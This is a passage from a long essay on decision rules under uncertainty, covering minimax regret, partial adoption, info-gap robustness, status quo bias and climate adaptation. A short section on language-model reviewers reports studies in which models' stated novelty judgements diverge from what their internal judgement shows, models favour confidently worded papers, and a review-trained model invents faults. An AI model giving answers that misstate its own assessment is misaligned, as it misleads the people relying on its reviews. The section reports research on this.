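Minimax regret also uses trial data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* explains that, in a choice between two treatments, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the welfare lost by choosing it. If the hospital refuses to adopt the new treatment, its largest regret is 50 percentage points, because the treatment might cure everyone. If it adopted the treatment whenever more than half of the 20 trial patients were cured, and tossed a coin when exactly ten were, its largest regret would be about 2 points. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes maximin as "intentionally ultra-conservative" and reports that minimax regret behaves well with randomised trial data.

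### Manski's case for adopting in part

In medicine, the existing treatment usually stays in use unless a trial gives strong evidence for the new one. Researchers conventionally design trials with a 5 per cent chance of approving a new treatment that is no better, but accept a 10 to 20 per cent chance of rejecting one that is better. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, sees no intrinsic reason for a planner to weigh the two errors so differently. He proposes that planners decide how many people should receive the new treatment, as investors decide how much to put into each asset.

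Manski illustrates the idea with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that infects everyone and kills all who go untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half survive. Manski thinks people can reasonably argue for either choice. The case for splitting becomes much stronger if infections come in two waves, because the first wave reveals which treatment works and everyone in the second wave then survives.

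Manski applies the same reasoning to a school district that is considering a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Pupils now complete an average of 2.7 grades in the four years after middle school. Nobody knows what the average would be with the programme, so it could be anything from 0 to 4. Under the formula, the district gives the programme to (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0), or 32.5 per cent, of the first group of pupils. Each year it uses these pupils' progress to narrow the range, then applies the formula again to the next group.

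| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share of new pupils who receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

A district that followed maximin would give the programme to nobody in the first year, because the average could be 0. It would then have no results, so the range would still be 0 to 4 the next year, and the district would refuse again. Manski argues similarly in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that institutional deference to the status quo may have benefits but can prevent a society from ever learning whether an innovation is any good. The paper extends the analysis to voting and to negotiation between two parties, where no single planner can decide to try the innovation on part of the population.

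Manski's scheme would involve far more people than a normal trial does. American drug approval trials typically give the new drug to two or three thousand people, though millions might eventually take it. These trials also tend to be short and to measure proxies, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks, while the school district observes the outcome it cares about. But the district puts a third of its pupils into a programme it knows nothing about, and parents might reasonably object. Manski replies that no group makes a sacrifice for later ones, since each year's share is the minimax-regret choice for that year's pupils alone. This reply will satisfy only people who already accept minimax regret.

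### Plans that cannot be divided

*Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) limits the argument for partial adoption to cases without large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently. Many ambitious plans have large fixed costs or raise such objections. A government could set different carbon taxes for different firms, but because all the firms share one climate, the consequences would not be confined to those that paid less.

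The moral objection to partial adoption is that similar people should receive similar treatment. Everyone has the same chance of receiving the policy, but only some people get it. Democracies usually require more equality than that, although they accept random tax audits and have used lotteries to draft soldiers. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, still discusses a preference for equal treatment as a possible objection.

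The formula also assumes that benefits rise in proportion to the share of people who receive the policy, and that the policy affects only those people. This is doubtful for plans that would change a whole system, as it was for half a relocation.

These objections count more against dividing a plan than against adopting it. When division is impossible and the status quo's performance is known, minimax regret still favours the plan if its largest possible gain exceeds its largest possible loss. But without division, the planner can't hedge or learn from part of the population before committing the rest.

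### Several optimal answers from the same data

The formula for partial adoption assumes the bounds are known. In practice the government has only an estimate of the effect in the neighboring country, and minimax regret may have more than one solution. Let k be the margin for differences between the countries and σ the standard error of the estimate. When k is less than about 1.25σ, the only optimal rule in this example is to adopt the policy for everyone if the estimate is positive and for nobody if it is negative. Even a weak positive result is then enough for full adoption, so the rule puts almost no burden of proof on the innovation. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when k is above this threshold, infinitely many rules are optimal, and these rules can give different adoption fractions for the same data.

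Suppose the estimate is 40 with a standard error of 5, and k is 50 as before. One optimal rule increases the fraction of the population given the policy in a straight line, from nobody at an estimate of −50 to everyone at 50, so here it gives the policy to 90 per cent. Another increases the fraction along an S-shaped curve and gives the policy to 84 per cent. The largest regret over all states is 25 for both rules, and it arises when the effect next door is zero. But if the effect next door is 40, regret can reach about 14 under the curved rule and about 9 under the straight-line rule.

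Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the straight-line rule because it calls for partial adoption least often, and policy makers may be reluctant to give a policy to only some of the people it could serve. A follow-up paper, *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026), recommends putting the estimates into the known-bounds formula when data are so plentiful that random error hardly matters, which also gives 90 per cent here. The disagreement makes minimax regret harder to explain to officials, but it gives little support to the status quo, since most people get the policy under both rules.

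### When regret also favours never adopting

A more serious difficulty arises when planners care about something other than the average. A government may want to protect the poorest tenth of households, or a doctor may worry most about the patients who survive the shortest time. In *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023) work out what minimax regret recommends when the planner wants to raise a quantile of outcomes, such as the 10th percentile (the level that a tenth of people fall at or below).

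Suppose outcomes lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and the planner knows the relevant quantile under the status quo. If that quantile is above one half, the only minimax-regret rule is never to adopt the new policy, whatever a trial shows. If it is below one half, adopting the policy for everyone is optimal by the same criterion, whatever the trial shows. If it is exactly one half, every rule is optimal.

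Partial adoption fails as a hedge here because a small change in the distribution of outcomes can move a quantile a long way. Suppose the 10th percentile is 0.7 because just under a tenth of people get 0 and everyone else gets 0.7. If the new policy gives its recipients 0, extending it to even a few people can push the share of people who get 0 above a tenth, and the 10th percentile drops from 0.7 to 0. The average would hardly change. Guggenberger and colleagues show that any rule that might adopt the policy, even if only after excellent trial results, has a regret of 0.7 in some state. Never adopting has a regret of at most 0.3, because the new policy can't raise the 10th percentile above 1.

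This result comes partly from how little the planner knows about the status quo. Guggenberger and colleagues find that, under some technical assumptions, a planner who knows the whole distribution of present outcomes and has no trial data can do as well by adopting for any share up to a certain limit as by never adopting.

Whether the status quo falls above or below the cut-off of one half also depends on where the analysts put the top of the scale. Suppose the 10th percentile of household income is 20,000 dollars under the status quo and the lowest possible income is zero. If analysts assume no policy could raise anyone's income above 30,000 dollars, the status quo is two-thirds of the way up the scale, and the government should never adopt the new policy. If they put the maximum at 100,000 dollars, the status quo is one-fifth of the way up, and the government should adopt the policy for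 everyone. Trial results would not change either recommendation.

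## How scenarios, models and reviewers can tilt the test before any rule is applied

Before anyone can apply a decision rule, somebody has to fill in a table of outcomes. Analysts choose which futures to consider, build the model that predicts the outcomes and decide how to record the status quo. Funders often rely on reviewers to score what no model covers. Any of these steps can favour incremental plans over ambitious ones, even when everyone agrees on the rule.

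### Looking for failures but not for windfalls

Analysts use stress tests to find the conditions in which a plan fails. In the five-future example, with a threshold of 45, they would find futures 4 and 5 for the ambitious plan and future 5 for the incremental one. They could just as easily search for conditions in which a plan does far better than required, but they seldom do. A search for outcomes above 100 would find futures 1 and 2 for the ambitious plan and none for the incremental plan. Omitting this search leaves out nothing about the incremental plan, but it gives managers a list of the ambitious plan's weaknesses without a list of its opportunities.

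The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory, which has a measure for each kind of search. He describes it in his chapter in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. The analyst starts with a best estimate of an uncertain quantity and a rough error size, s. The range of values to consider extends h times s on either side of the estimate. The method assumes neither probabilities nor a worst case, so h has no upper limit.

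Suppose f(x, u) is the outcome of plan x when the true value is u, r is the outcome the plan must achieve, and w is a welcome but inessential windfall.

- Robustness is the largest h for which f(x, u) ≥ r at every u in the range. Higher is better.
- Opportuneness is the smallest h for which f(x, u) ≥ w at one or more values of u in the range. Lower is better, because a small surprise is then enough to bring the windfall.

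Ben-Haim's example is an electric switch with a part that must travel a certain distance when a force acts on it. The distance equals the force divided by the mechanism's stiffness. With a force of 1, the part should travel 3 units in a standard design (stiffness 1/3) and 6 units in an innovative one (stiffness 1/6). Engineers have less experience with the innovative design, so Ben-Haim gives its stiffness an error of 1, three times the standard design's 1/3. If K is the estimated stiffness and s is its error, robustness is (1/r − K)/s and opportuneness is (K − 1/w)/s. The table applies these formulas to three distances.

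| Distance | Measure | Standard design | Innovative design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (required) | Robustness, higher is better | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2.8 (required) | Robustness, higher is better | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 8 (windfall) | Opportuneness, lower is better | 0.63 | 0.04 |

The standard design can easily manage a distance of 2, so its smaller error makes it more robust. The two designs are equally robust at 2.4. At 2.8 the standard design has almost no margin, and the innovative design is more robust despite its larger error. As with the domain criterion, a demanding requirement can favour the bolder option. Ben-Haim reasons similarly about replacing the present controls on nuclear weapons with more automated ones. If the present controls barely meet the safety requirement, robustness favours the innovation, but if they meet it by a wide margin, robustness probably favours keeping them.

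A larger s lowers a design's robustness but improves its opportuneness, or potential for windfalls. Analysts who calculate only robustness therefore count all the uncertainty about a new design against it. Ben-Haim observes that designers tend to be risk averse and prefer robustness, and he suggests using opportuneness to break ties, so windfalls usually come second even in a theory that includes them.

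### One estimate or many futures

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap, objects in *The rise and rise of voodoo decision making* (2022) that the method measures robustness only around one estimate. It widens a range of values around the estimate until it reaches the first value for which the plan fails. The size of this range, which engineers have long called the radius of stability, does not show how the plan performs further out. Under deep uncertainty the estimate may be little better than a guess, so the true value may well lie in the unexamined region outside the range.

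Sniedovich quotes several researchers who agree. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison of decision rules partly for this reason. McCarthy, who had published info-gap studies himself, wrote in 2014 that the method overstates how much uncertainty it can handle.

The objection matters little for a switch if manufacturing errors stay close to the design value. It is much more serious for plans meant for unusual conditions, because Ben-Haim's procedure first rejects any plan that would miss its requirement if the best estimate were correct. Suppose the best estimate is that floods will stay as they are. Higher dikes would pass this first check, but moving a town off its flood plain would look unacceptably expensive. The analyst would drop that plan, although it might be the only acceptable one if floods became much worse.

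Testing plans across many futures removes the dependence on one estimate, but the results may depend on which futures the analysts include. McPhail, Maier and colleagues measured this effect in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (2020), using a standard test problem in which a town must decide how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Too much pollution can push the lake past a tipping point. They tested 4,611 release plans in 18,000 futures and chose the futures in three ways: clustered around four contrasting cases, lined up from worst to best, or spread evenly over all the possibilities. They scored every plan with eleven robustness rules.

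Changing how the futures were chosen generally changed the robustness scores by more than 10 per cent, but the ranking of the plans usually stayed similar. Varying the number of futures in a set from 20 to 100 made little difference to the scores or the ranking. The main exceptions were rules that measure the shape of the distribution of outcomes, such as its skew.

The stable rankings are reassuring for an agency that wants the best plan on a list, but less so for one that screens plans against a fixed pass mark, because a plan's score can fall below the mark without changing its rank. The California water plan, for example, would have missed a 90 per cent mark so narrowly that a different sample of futures could have let it pass.

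Rankings may also be less stable when ambitious plans are on the list. All 4,611 plans were schedules for the same kind of action, and a search algorithm had picked them because they did well in a single reference future. McPhail and colleagues warn that their results may be specific to this case. They also cite an airport-planning experiment by Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of passenger demand, but lost when the range was wide. In the five-future example, the ranking also reverses if analysts leave out futures 1 and 2 as far-fetched, because the ambitious plan's mean falls from 98 to about 47, below the incremental plan's 50.

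### Plans that do not fit the model

The choice of model limits which futures analysts can consider. In the lake problem, the uncertain inputs are the natural inflow of pollution (its average and its variability), the rates at which the lake removes and recycles pollution, and the discount rate. The town controls only its yearly releases. Dredging the lake bed might change the recycling rate, but the model treats that rate as outside the town's control, so analysts would have to rebuild the model or leave the plan out. This may partly explain why three quarters of the studies that Few and colleagues reviewed considered only adjustments within the existing system.

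A model may be able to represent an ambitious plan but give it a much wider error band. Suppose analysts fit a straight line to n past observations of water use at different prices. The standard error of the line's prediction of average use at a new price x₀ is

σ √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where x̄ is the average past price and σ is the scatter of the observations around the line. In an invented case with 25 observations, an average price of $1.00 and a standard deviation of 10 cents, the error is about 0.22σ at a price of $1.05 and about 4σ at $3.00. The plan to triple the price gets a band 18 times as wide as the plan to raise it slightly.

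This width reflects real ignorance if nobody knows how households respond to such a price. The true uncertainty may be even greater, because the formula holds only if the line stays straight. But if a similar city has charged $3.00 for years, much of the width comes from using only local records. The same is true if engineers can calculate a plan's effect from physics, as they often can for replacing leaking pipes.

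Analysts can also produce a misleading result by treating the plans unequally. If the coming climate is unlike anything in the records, predictions for present practice are extrapolations too, so giving a new plan a wide uncertainty band and the status quo a narrow one makes the new plan look riskier by comparison than it is. Analysts can check whether the wide band is justified by asking what evidence would narrow it. If only a trial of the plan would provide that evidence, the ignorance is probably real. If someone already has the evidence, the analysts should use it before they screen the plan.

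The width of the error band can decide which design wins. In Ben-Haim's example, the innovative design loses at a required distance of 2 because its error is 1. It would win if its error were below 2/3, even if that were nearly twice the standard design's error. Ben-Haim chose these errors as an illustration, but in practice analysts often have little basis for choosing them. Hayes and colleagues, whom Sniedovich also quotes, list the arbitrary way users set the error model among info-gap's practical problems.

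### The status quo as a safe zero

Analysts may fix the status quo at zero or its present value, without modeling how it performs in each future, and measure every plan as a gain or loss from there. In the five-future example, the status quo falls to 20 in future 5. If analysts recorded it as 50 throughout, the ambitious plan would appear to lose 40 in that future instead of 10, and the incremental plan would appear to lose 20 when it actually gains 10.

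A fixed baseline also makes maximin keep the status quo whatever the evidence, provided the plan fails to help in at least one future. In the version of the example where the ambitious plan yields 45 in future 5, the plan won under maximin because present practice did so badly there. With the status quo at 50 in every future, the plan would lose because its worst case is 40. This mistake most harms plans meant for futures in which present practice breaks down, and analysts can avoid it by testing the status quo like any other plan.

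A preference for the present is harder to correct when it lies in people's judgement. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had and 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred what they had and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable service.

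Their reversal test is for people who think that changing some quantity in one direction would make things worse. If these people think that a change in the opposite direction would also make things worse, they are claiming that the present value is better than any nearby value. Few values have that property, so people who make this claim need a reason to believe that the present one does. Without a reason, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their view.

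Bostrom and Ord apply the test to a safe, affordable treatment that would raise human intelligence. Critics worry that it would make people more competitive, more easily bored or better at inventing weapons. But few of them would want to lower intelligence, so they have to explain why the present level is about right.

One possible reason to favor the status quo is that evolution has already produced the best value. Bostrom and Ord find this plausible for the ratio of heart size to body size but not for intelligence. Larger brains once had serious drawbacks because food was scarce and large heads made birth dangerous, but modern agriculture and medicine have reduced both problems. Another possible reason is that the transition would be too burdensome. The United States might reasonably keep its units of measurement even if metric units are better. Making everyone four inches taller would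 have no obvious benefit and would require changes to clothes, buildings and vehicles, so it is better to keep people's current heights.

Bostrom and Ord propose a second version of the test that takes account of transition costs. Suppose a poison in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment can exactly offset the loss. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence starts to rise above its original level. If people would not add more poison to stop the rise, they apparently think the higher level is better, even after allowing for the costs of adjusting to it.

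A water board could use the test too. If it thinks that recycling more water and recycling less would both be mistakes, it should be able to explain why. It might have a good reason, such as pipes and treatment plants that suit the present volume. But the test requires a quantity that can go up or down, and many plans to change a whole system do not have one. Bostrom and Ord also note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one. The test is therefore better at revealing bias against moderate changes than against transformative ones.

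### How expert reviewers treat novelty

Research funders rarely have a model of what a project will achieve, so they ask experts to score proposals. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied this process in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease. Each evaluator rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who wrote them or who else was scoring them.

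To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. The expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel (standard error 0.64), a difference of about one standard deviation of the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for the penalty, and at low levels of novelty, a small increase in novelty raised the score.

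This is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. The estimate comes from 689 of the 2,130 scores and adjusts for topic, format and the author's publication record. Without these adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, and could not be distinguished from zero. Boudreau and colleagues defend the adjustments by showing that the penalty generally grew as they added more. They also acknowledge that highly novel proposals may have been worse on average. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points. Doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of that penalty.

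The experiment gives firmer evidence about expertise because it assigned proposals at random. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away, probably because they could see more of its faults. The novelty penalty did not depend on this distance, so a panel of outsiders would give all proposals higher scores but penalize novel ones just as much.

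Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined which US National Institutes of Health grants were renewed. They studied risk, which is not the same as novelty, since a new idea can be safe. Their four measures included how far investigators moved from their previous work and how often projects had extreme results. By all four, riskier grants were renewed markedly less often, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. Renewal is decided after the first grant, so reviewers may have been responding partly to disappointing results. Even so, an investigator who expects to need a renewal has a reason to propose something safer.

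Averaging reviewers' scores can work against novel ideas even if no reviewer is biased. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that funders usually average the scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. A proposal with scores of 10, 9, 3 and 2 averages 6 and loses to one with scores of 7, 7, 6 and 6, which averages 6.5. However, Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so averaging cannot explain the penalty in their experiment.

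A single overall score may also hide whether a reviewer marked a proposal down for its small expected benefit or its high chance of failure. In *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Bento (2025) has registered a field experiment to test whether other scoring methods would reveal reviewers' risk aversion.

### How language models treat novelty

Language models have a different weakness as reviewers. They tend to avoid extreme judgements. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the novelty of machine learning ideas on a five-point scale, with a list of related work for comparison. The models mostly gave ratings of 3 or 4, and rarely called an idea "not novel" or gave it the top rating. Such ratings overstate the novelty of incremental ideas and understate the novelty of very original ones.

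The models may detect more novelty than their ratings show. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) finds that their reasoning often matches that of human judges, even though their final ratings tend towards the middle. Its method extracts a novelty judgement from the model's internal activity and uses it to guide the final answer. This improved performance by 22 per cent over strong alternatives.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found a similar gap between what much newer models judge and what they say. Zyskind asked models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. All six leading systems had gaps of 30 to 90 percentage points, and more capable models tended to have larger ones. The models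 correctly identified 88 to 100 per cent of studied questions when they had the relevant papers, so they mostly erred by making new questions seem studied. When Zyskind built the answer directly from the model's judgement and separate checks of the cited papers, the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that plainly called the question unstudied rose from 8 to 95 per cent.

These experiments measure whether models recognise novelty, not whether they would reject a novel plan. Whether any bias in their overall judgement favours or penalises novelty may depend on their training. *NovBench* (2026) compared GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, with a model trained on peer reviews. GPT-4o assessed novelty more favourably, while the model trained on reviews was more critical and sometimes appeared to invent faults. An institution that trains AI critics on past reviews may therefore make them more cautious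 than the reviewers were.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested whether wording also affects reviewers' verdicts, by rewriting papers in more or less confident language without changing their scientific content. Language-model reviewers substantially preferred the confident versions, often by enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Ambitious plans usually involve more uncertainty than incremental ones, so a reviewer with this preference would penalise planners for being honest about it. The paper recommends testing automated reviewers on reworded versions of the same text to see whether their verdicts change.

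## What robustness has cost in case studies, and how far staging lowers the cost

A bias towards caution matters in practice only if institutions lose something by it. Mathematicians and economists have used models to measure the losses from robust choices, and planners adapting to climate change have recorded which of their plans they carried out.

### The price of robustness

The price of robustness is the performance a planner gives up, on average or in a reference future, to do better across the ensemble. The term comes from *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004), which deals with plans that must stay within a limit when some quantities are uncertain. Suppose a haulier wants to load a lorry with the most valuable cargo it can legally carry, but knows each item's weight only roughly. Older methods protected against every item being at its maximum possible weight at once. That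 almost never happens, so the lorry would usually leave with unused capacity.

Bertsimas and Sim let the planner set a budget of uncertainty, Γ, which is the number of items that may reach their maximum weight together. The load must then satisfy

estimated weight + extra weight of the Γ items whose errors would add the most ≤ capacity.

Γ is the number of items whose weights the plan allows to be wrong at once. With Γ at zero, the planner trusts the estimates completely, and with Γ equal to the number of items, the plan is fully protected. In a test with 200 items whose weights could be wrong by up to 10 per cent, full protection reduced the cargo's value by 5.5 per cent. Setting Γ at about 37 reduced it by only 1.5 per cent and kept the chance of an overload below 0.6 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for a load that exactly fills the lorry by its estimated weight. Most of the loss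 under full protection, 4 percentage points, therefore came from removing that last 0.6 per cent of risk. *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026) uses the same method to set the prices of many products without planning for the worst demand for all of them at once.

The small loss from robustness depends on the errors being small and independent, so that they mostly cancel out. Errors in public plans often occur together, as they did in most of the Californian water plan's failures. A transformative plan is also more like a lorry carrying one very large crate than one carrying 200 parcels, since no other errors offset a mistake in the crate's estimated weight.

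The loss in average performance is much larger in the five-future example. Choosing the incremental plan over the ambitious one raises the worst outcome from 10 to 30 but lowers the equal-weight mean from 98 to 52. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as accepting a small decrease in expected performance for a significant increase in the worst cases. By that definition the incremental plan would hardly count as robust, since choosing it cuts the mean nearly in half. Defenders of robustness who use this definition and critics who have maximin in mind are probably sometimes arguing about different criteria.

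Planners can also choose how much robustness to require. In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) criticise much of the technical literature for recommending a high level of protection, or fixing a worst-case target in advance, without considering how much performance is lost elsewhere. They illustrate the trade-off with a person who draws 50 balls from an urn, replacing each one, and then guesses the share of black balls in the urn. The payment is 1 minus the squared error. The obvious guess is the share in the sample, and a more robust guess moves a tenth of the way from there towards one half.

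In this example, the robust guess lowers the largest expected error by 19 per cent and raises the average error, with all urns equally likely, by 6 per cent. Putting about 96 per cent of the weight on the sample minimises the average error, and putting about 88 per cent on it minimises the largest expected error, so the two aims lead to fairly similar guesses. The average error rises only a little because the guesser can adjust the weight by any amount. A board that must choose between one bold plan and one timid plan cannot make such fine adjustments, and should expect to give up more average performance for robustness.

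### A lake with an unknown threshold

The standard test problem for these methods is the town's lake described earlier, with its uncertain pollution threshold. According to the reading list *The Lake Problem*, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock showed in 2003 that planners who maximise expected benefit can cause the lake to collapse periodically when they are unsure where the threshold is.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, used a simple simulation of the lake to compare five approaches. One maximised expected utility, and another followed the precautionary principle, which favours avoiding serious harm even without proof that it will occur. The other three were versions of robust decision-making: giving up some optimal performance to depend less on assumptions, looking for acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open.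 All three led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of alternatives is rich enough.

A robustness test can seem to penalize ambition much more when analysts apply it to three proposals rather than three hundred. With a long list, they may find a plan that avoids most of the damage and does only slightly worse on average, whereas the only protective plan on a short list may do much worse on average.

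The lake is a poor model of a transformative plan, however, because the bold choice is to do more of what the town already does, which is release pollution. By being careful, the town gives up some agricultural and industrial income to protect a lake it may be unable to restore, and few critics of robustness would object to that.

### Climate studies in which the robust choice was the more active one

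In climate policy, inaction is often the risky option. Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015), in *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report of the IPCC*, ranked limits on total carbon emissions under different attitudes to uncertainty. According to McPhail and colleagues, the study compared maximin, ordinary expected utility, and a mixed rule called maxmin expected utility, which uses several probability distributions and picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across them is highest.

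The choice of decision rule affected the result about as much as the discount rate, which climate economists have argued over for decades. Limiting warming to 2°C was compatible with some of the decision criteria, but not with the expected-utility framework that economists normally use. A cautious rule supported the more demanding policy better than an average did.

Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe in some detail, is more direct evidence against the general complaint. It compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and the two together. The study modeled an economy of many energy buyers with different preferences, whose choices affected later prices and policy. It narrowed the uncertainty to the five quantities that mattered most to the decision, and scored each policy by its regret across the resulting futures.

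The combined policy could outperform the tax alone if buyers differed in their preferences and either the new technologies became much cheaper as more people adopted them or people learned about a technology by using it. Robalino and Lempert then found that the combined policy was the better choice when severe climate damage and a departure from textbook economic assumptions about learning and returns to scale were both at least moderately likely.

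So a test based on regret favoured the policy that did more. But the study is weaker evidence about plans that depend on one uncertain benefit. Adding a subsidy to the tax makes the policy a hedge as well as a larger intervention, because the subsidy works through a different channel and gives the policy a second way to succeed. The tax alone could still be the better choice if either probability was low.

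### Why adaptation in the field stayed incremental

Governments may never carry out bold plans that score well in models. Wise, Fazey and colleagues (2014), in *Reconceptualising adaptation to climate change as part of pathways of change*, reviewed a sample of about a tenth of the 1,423 articles on climate adaptation from the previous decade, and added case studies from their experience. They found few completed actions, considering how much money had gone into the research. Most were incremental and dealt with immediate causes of vulnerability, such as a low sea wall. Far fewer changed the system that had put people at risk.

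None of the adaptation plans in these case studies stalled because a cautious decision method, such as a robustness test, had rejected it. Australian coastal councils had to choose between defending property and retreating from the shore, with small budgets, little leadership from higher levels of government and state policies that were ambiguous and not binding. The few that acted did so largely to limit their legal liability and protect public assets. American cities lacked a national framework and effective ways to raise money. By June 2012, 47 of the poorest countries had completed national adaptation programmes, but few had put them into effect, partly because it remained unclear who would do so and how.

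Later evidence fits this explanation. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, examined 238 papers on adaptation pathways, a method that arranges actions in sequence and switches between them as conditions change. They report that pathways have often been incremental, and that governments have fully implemented few of them. They give three reasons:

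- Most planning law assumes a fixed plan, and an adaptive one fits it badly.
- Officials are reluctant to leave developers unsure about future rules.
- Developers want quick returns, and the politicians who grant permits face short electoral cycles.

American courts have rejected adaptive water plans because the plans did not specify how the agency would meet its legal duties. A fixed plan would have been easier to defend in court, regardless of its merits.

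Street, Dunlop and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The transformation-mainstreaming conundrum*, drawing on their work with governments, utilities and businesses. Organisations want adaptation to change how they operate but also to fit existing budgets, mandates and procedures, and these aims often conflict. Funders prefer a one-off programme with well-defined outcomes, while a transformative plan usually needs years of experiment. Risk assessors look for familiar, separate hazards with known controls. Agencies also tend to work on what they can control. Australian emergency services, for example, concentrate on measures such as burning off undergrowth, although much of the vulnerability comes from planning rules they don't control.

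Decision methods deserve some of the blame. Wise and colleagues argue that pathway methods mostly suit cases with a clear decision-maker and agreed goals. Analysts who use them tend to take existing institutions for granted, so they tend to focus on immediate causes. Haasnoot and colleagues cite a related criticism by Bosomworth and others. Most pathway studies start from the present system and identify the point at which it stops meeting its objectives, which may lead planners to patch the system each time it nears a limit.

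Haasnoot, who helped to develop the method, and colleagues reply that the search for limits can also expose the need for transformation, provided analysts look beyond 2100 and include unlikely but severe futures. For part of Miami, a pathways analysis showed that flood defences could delay, but not prevent, the need to change how the city used its land. In New Zealand, people who were shown the limits of a gravity-drained stormwater system worked out a sequence of much larger changes. These are good counterexamples, although they show only that planners recognised the need for a transformation, not that they carried one out.

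Institutions may influence robustness tests most through the objectives they set. Street and colleagues describe a long-standing aim of Australian conservation policy, which is to keep species where they have historically lived. That aim becomes unachievable as the climate shifts. A test that used it as the pass mark would fail any plan that helped a new ecosystem become established, but would give some credit to plans that only slowed the loss of the old one. This bias would come from the mandate, even though the analysts had applied the method correctly.

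Nobody seems to have compared similar agencies with and without robustness tests, so it is impossible to say how much the methods contributed to governments acting incrementally. Budgets, mandates and politics look like the larger cause. Governments acted incrementally even without such tests, and they have failed to carry out even the plans that the methods recommended.

### Adding a pilot to the five-future example

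If planners can try an ambitious plan and stop when it goes badly, they may keep most of its benefits at a lower risk. Suppose the board in the five-future example can run a pilot that takes 5 points off every result and reveals which future is coming. The board then adopts the ambitious plan in futures 1 to 3 and the incremental plan in futures 4 and 5. With the 5 points deducted, its results are 195, 145, 85, 55 and 25.

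| Plan | Mean | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Futures at 45 or more | Futures at 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 52 | 30 | 145 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ambitious, adopted at once | 98 | 10 | 20 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Pilot first | 101 | 25 | 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The staged plan has the best mean and by far the smallest regret, and it wins or ties at both thresholds. It passes the test at 45, which the ambitious plan failed. Maximin still ranks the incremental plan higher, by 30 to 25. A cheaper pilot would not change that ranking, because in future 5 the pilot only leads the board to the plan that ranks first under maximin anyway, so any pilot cost makes the worst case worse. This is another example of maximin's insensitivity to evidence. The signal-to-noise rule also still ranks the staged plan well below the incremental one, at 1.6 against 4.3, because the staged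 plan's outcomes vary widely.

Option value is the economists' term for the gain from being able to wait before choosing. With a free pilot the mean would be 106, against 98 for adopting the ambitious plan at once, so the option is worth 8 points, all from avoiding a shortfall of 20 in each of the two bad futures. If the ambitious plan lost 120 in future 5 instead of gaining 10, adopting it at once would have a mean of 72 and the option would be worth 34. Pilots are most valuable for plans that could do serious damage, as long as the damage would come after the point where the plan can be stopped.

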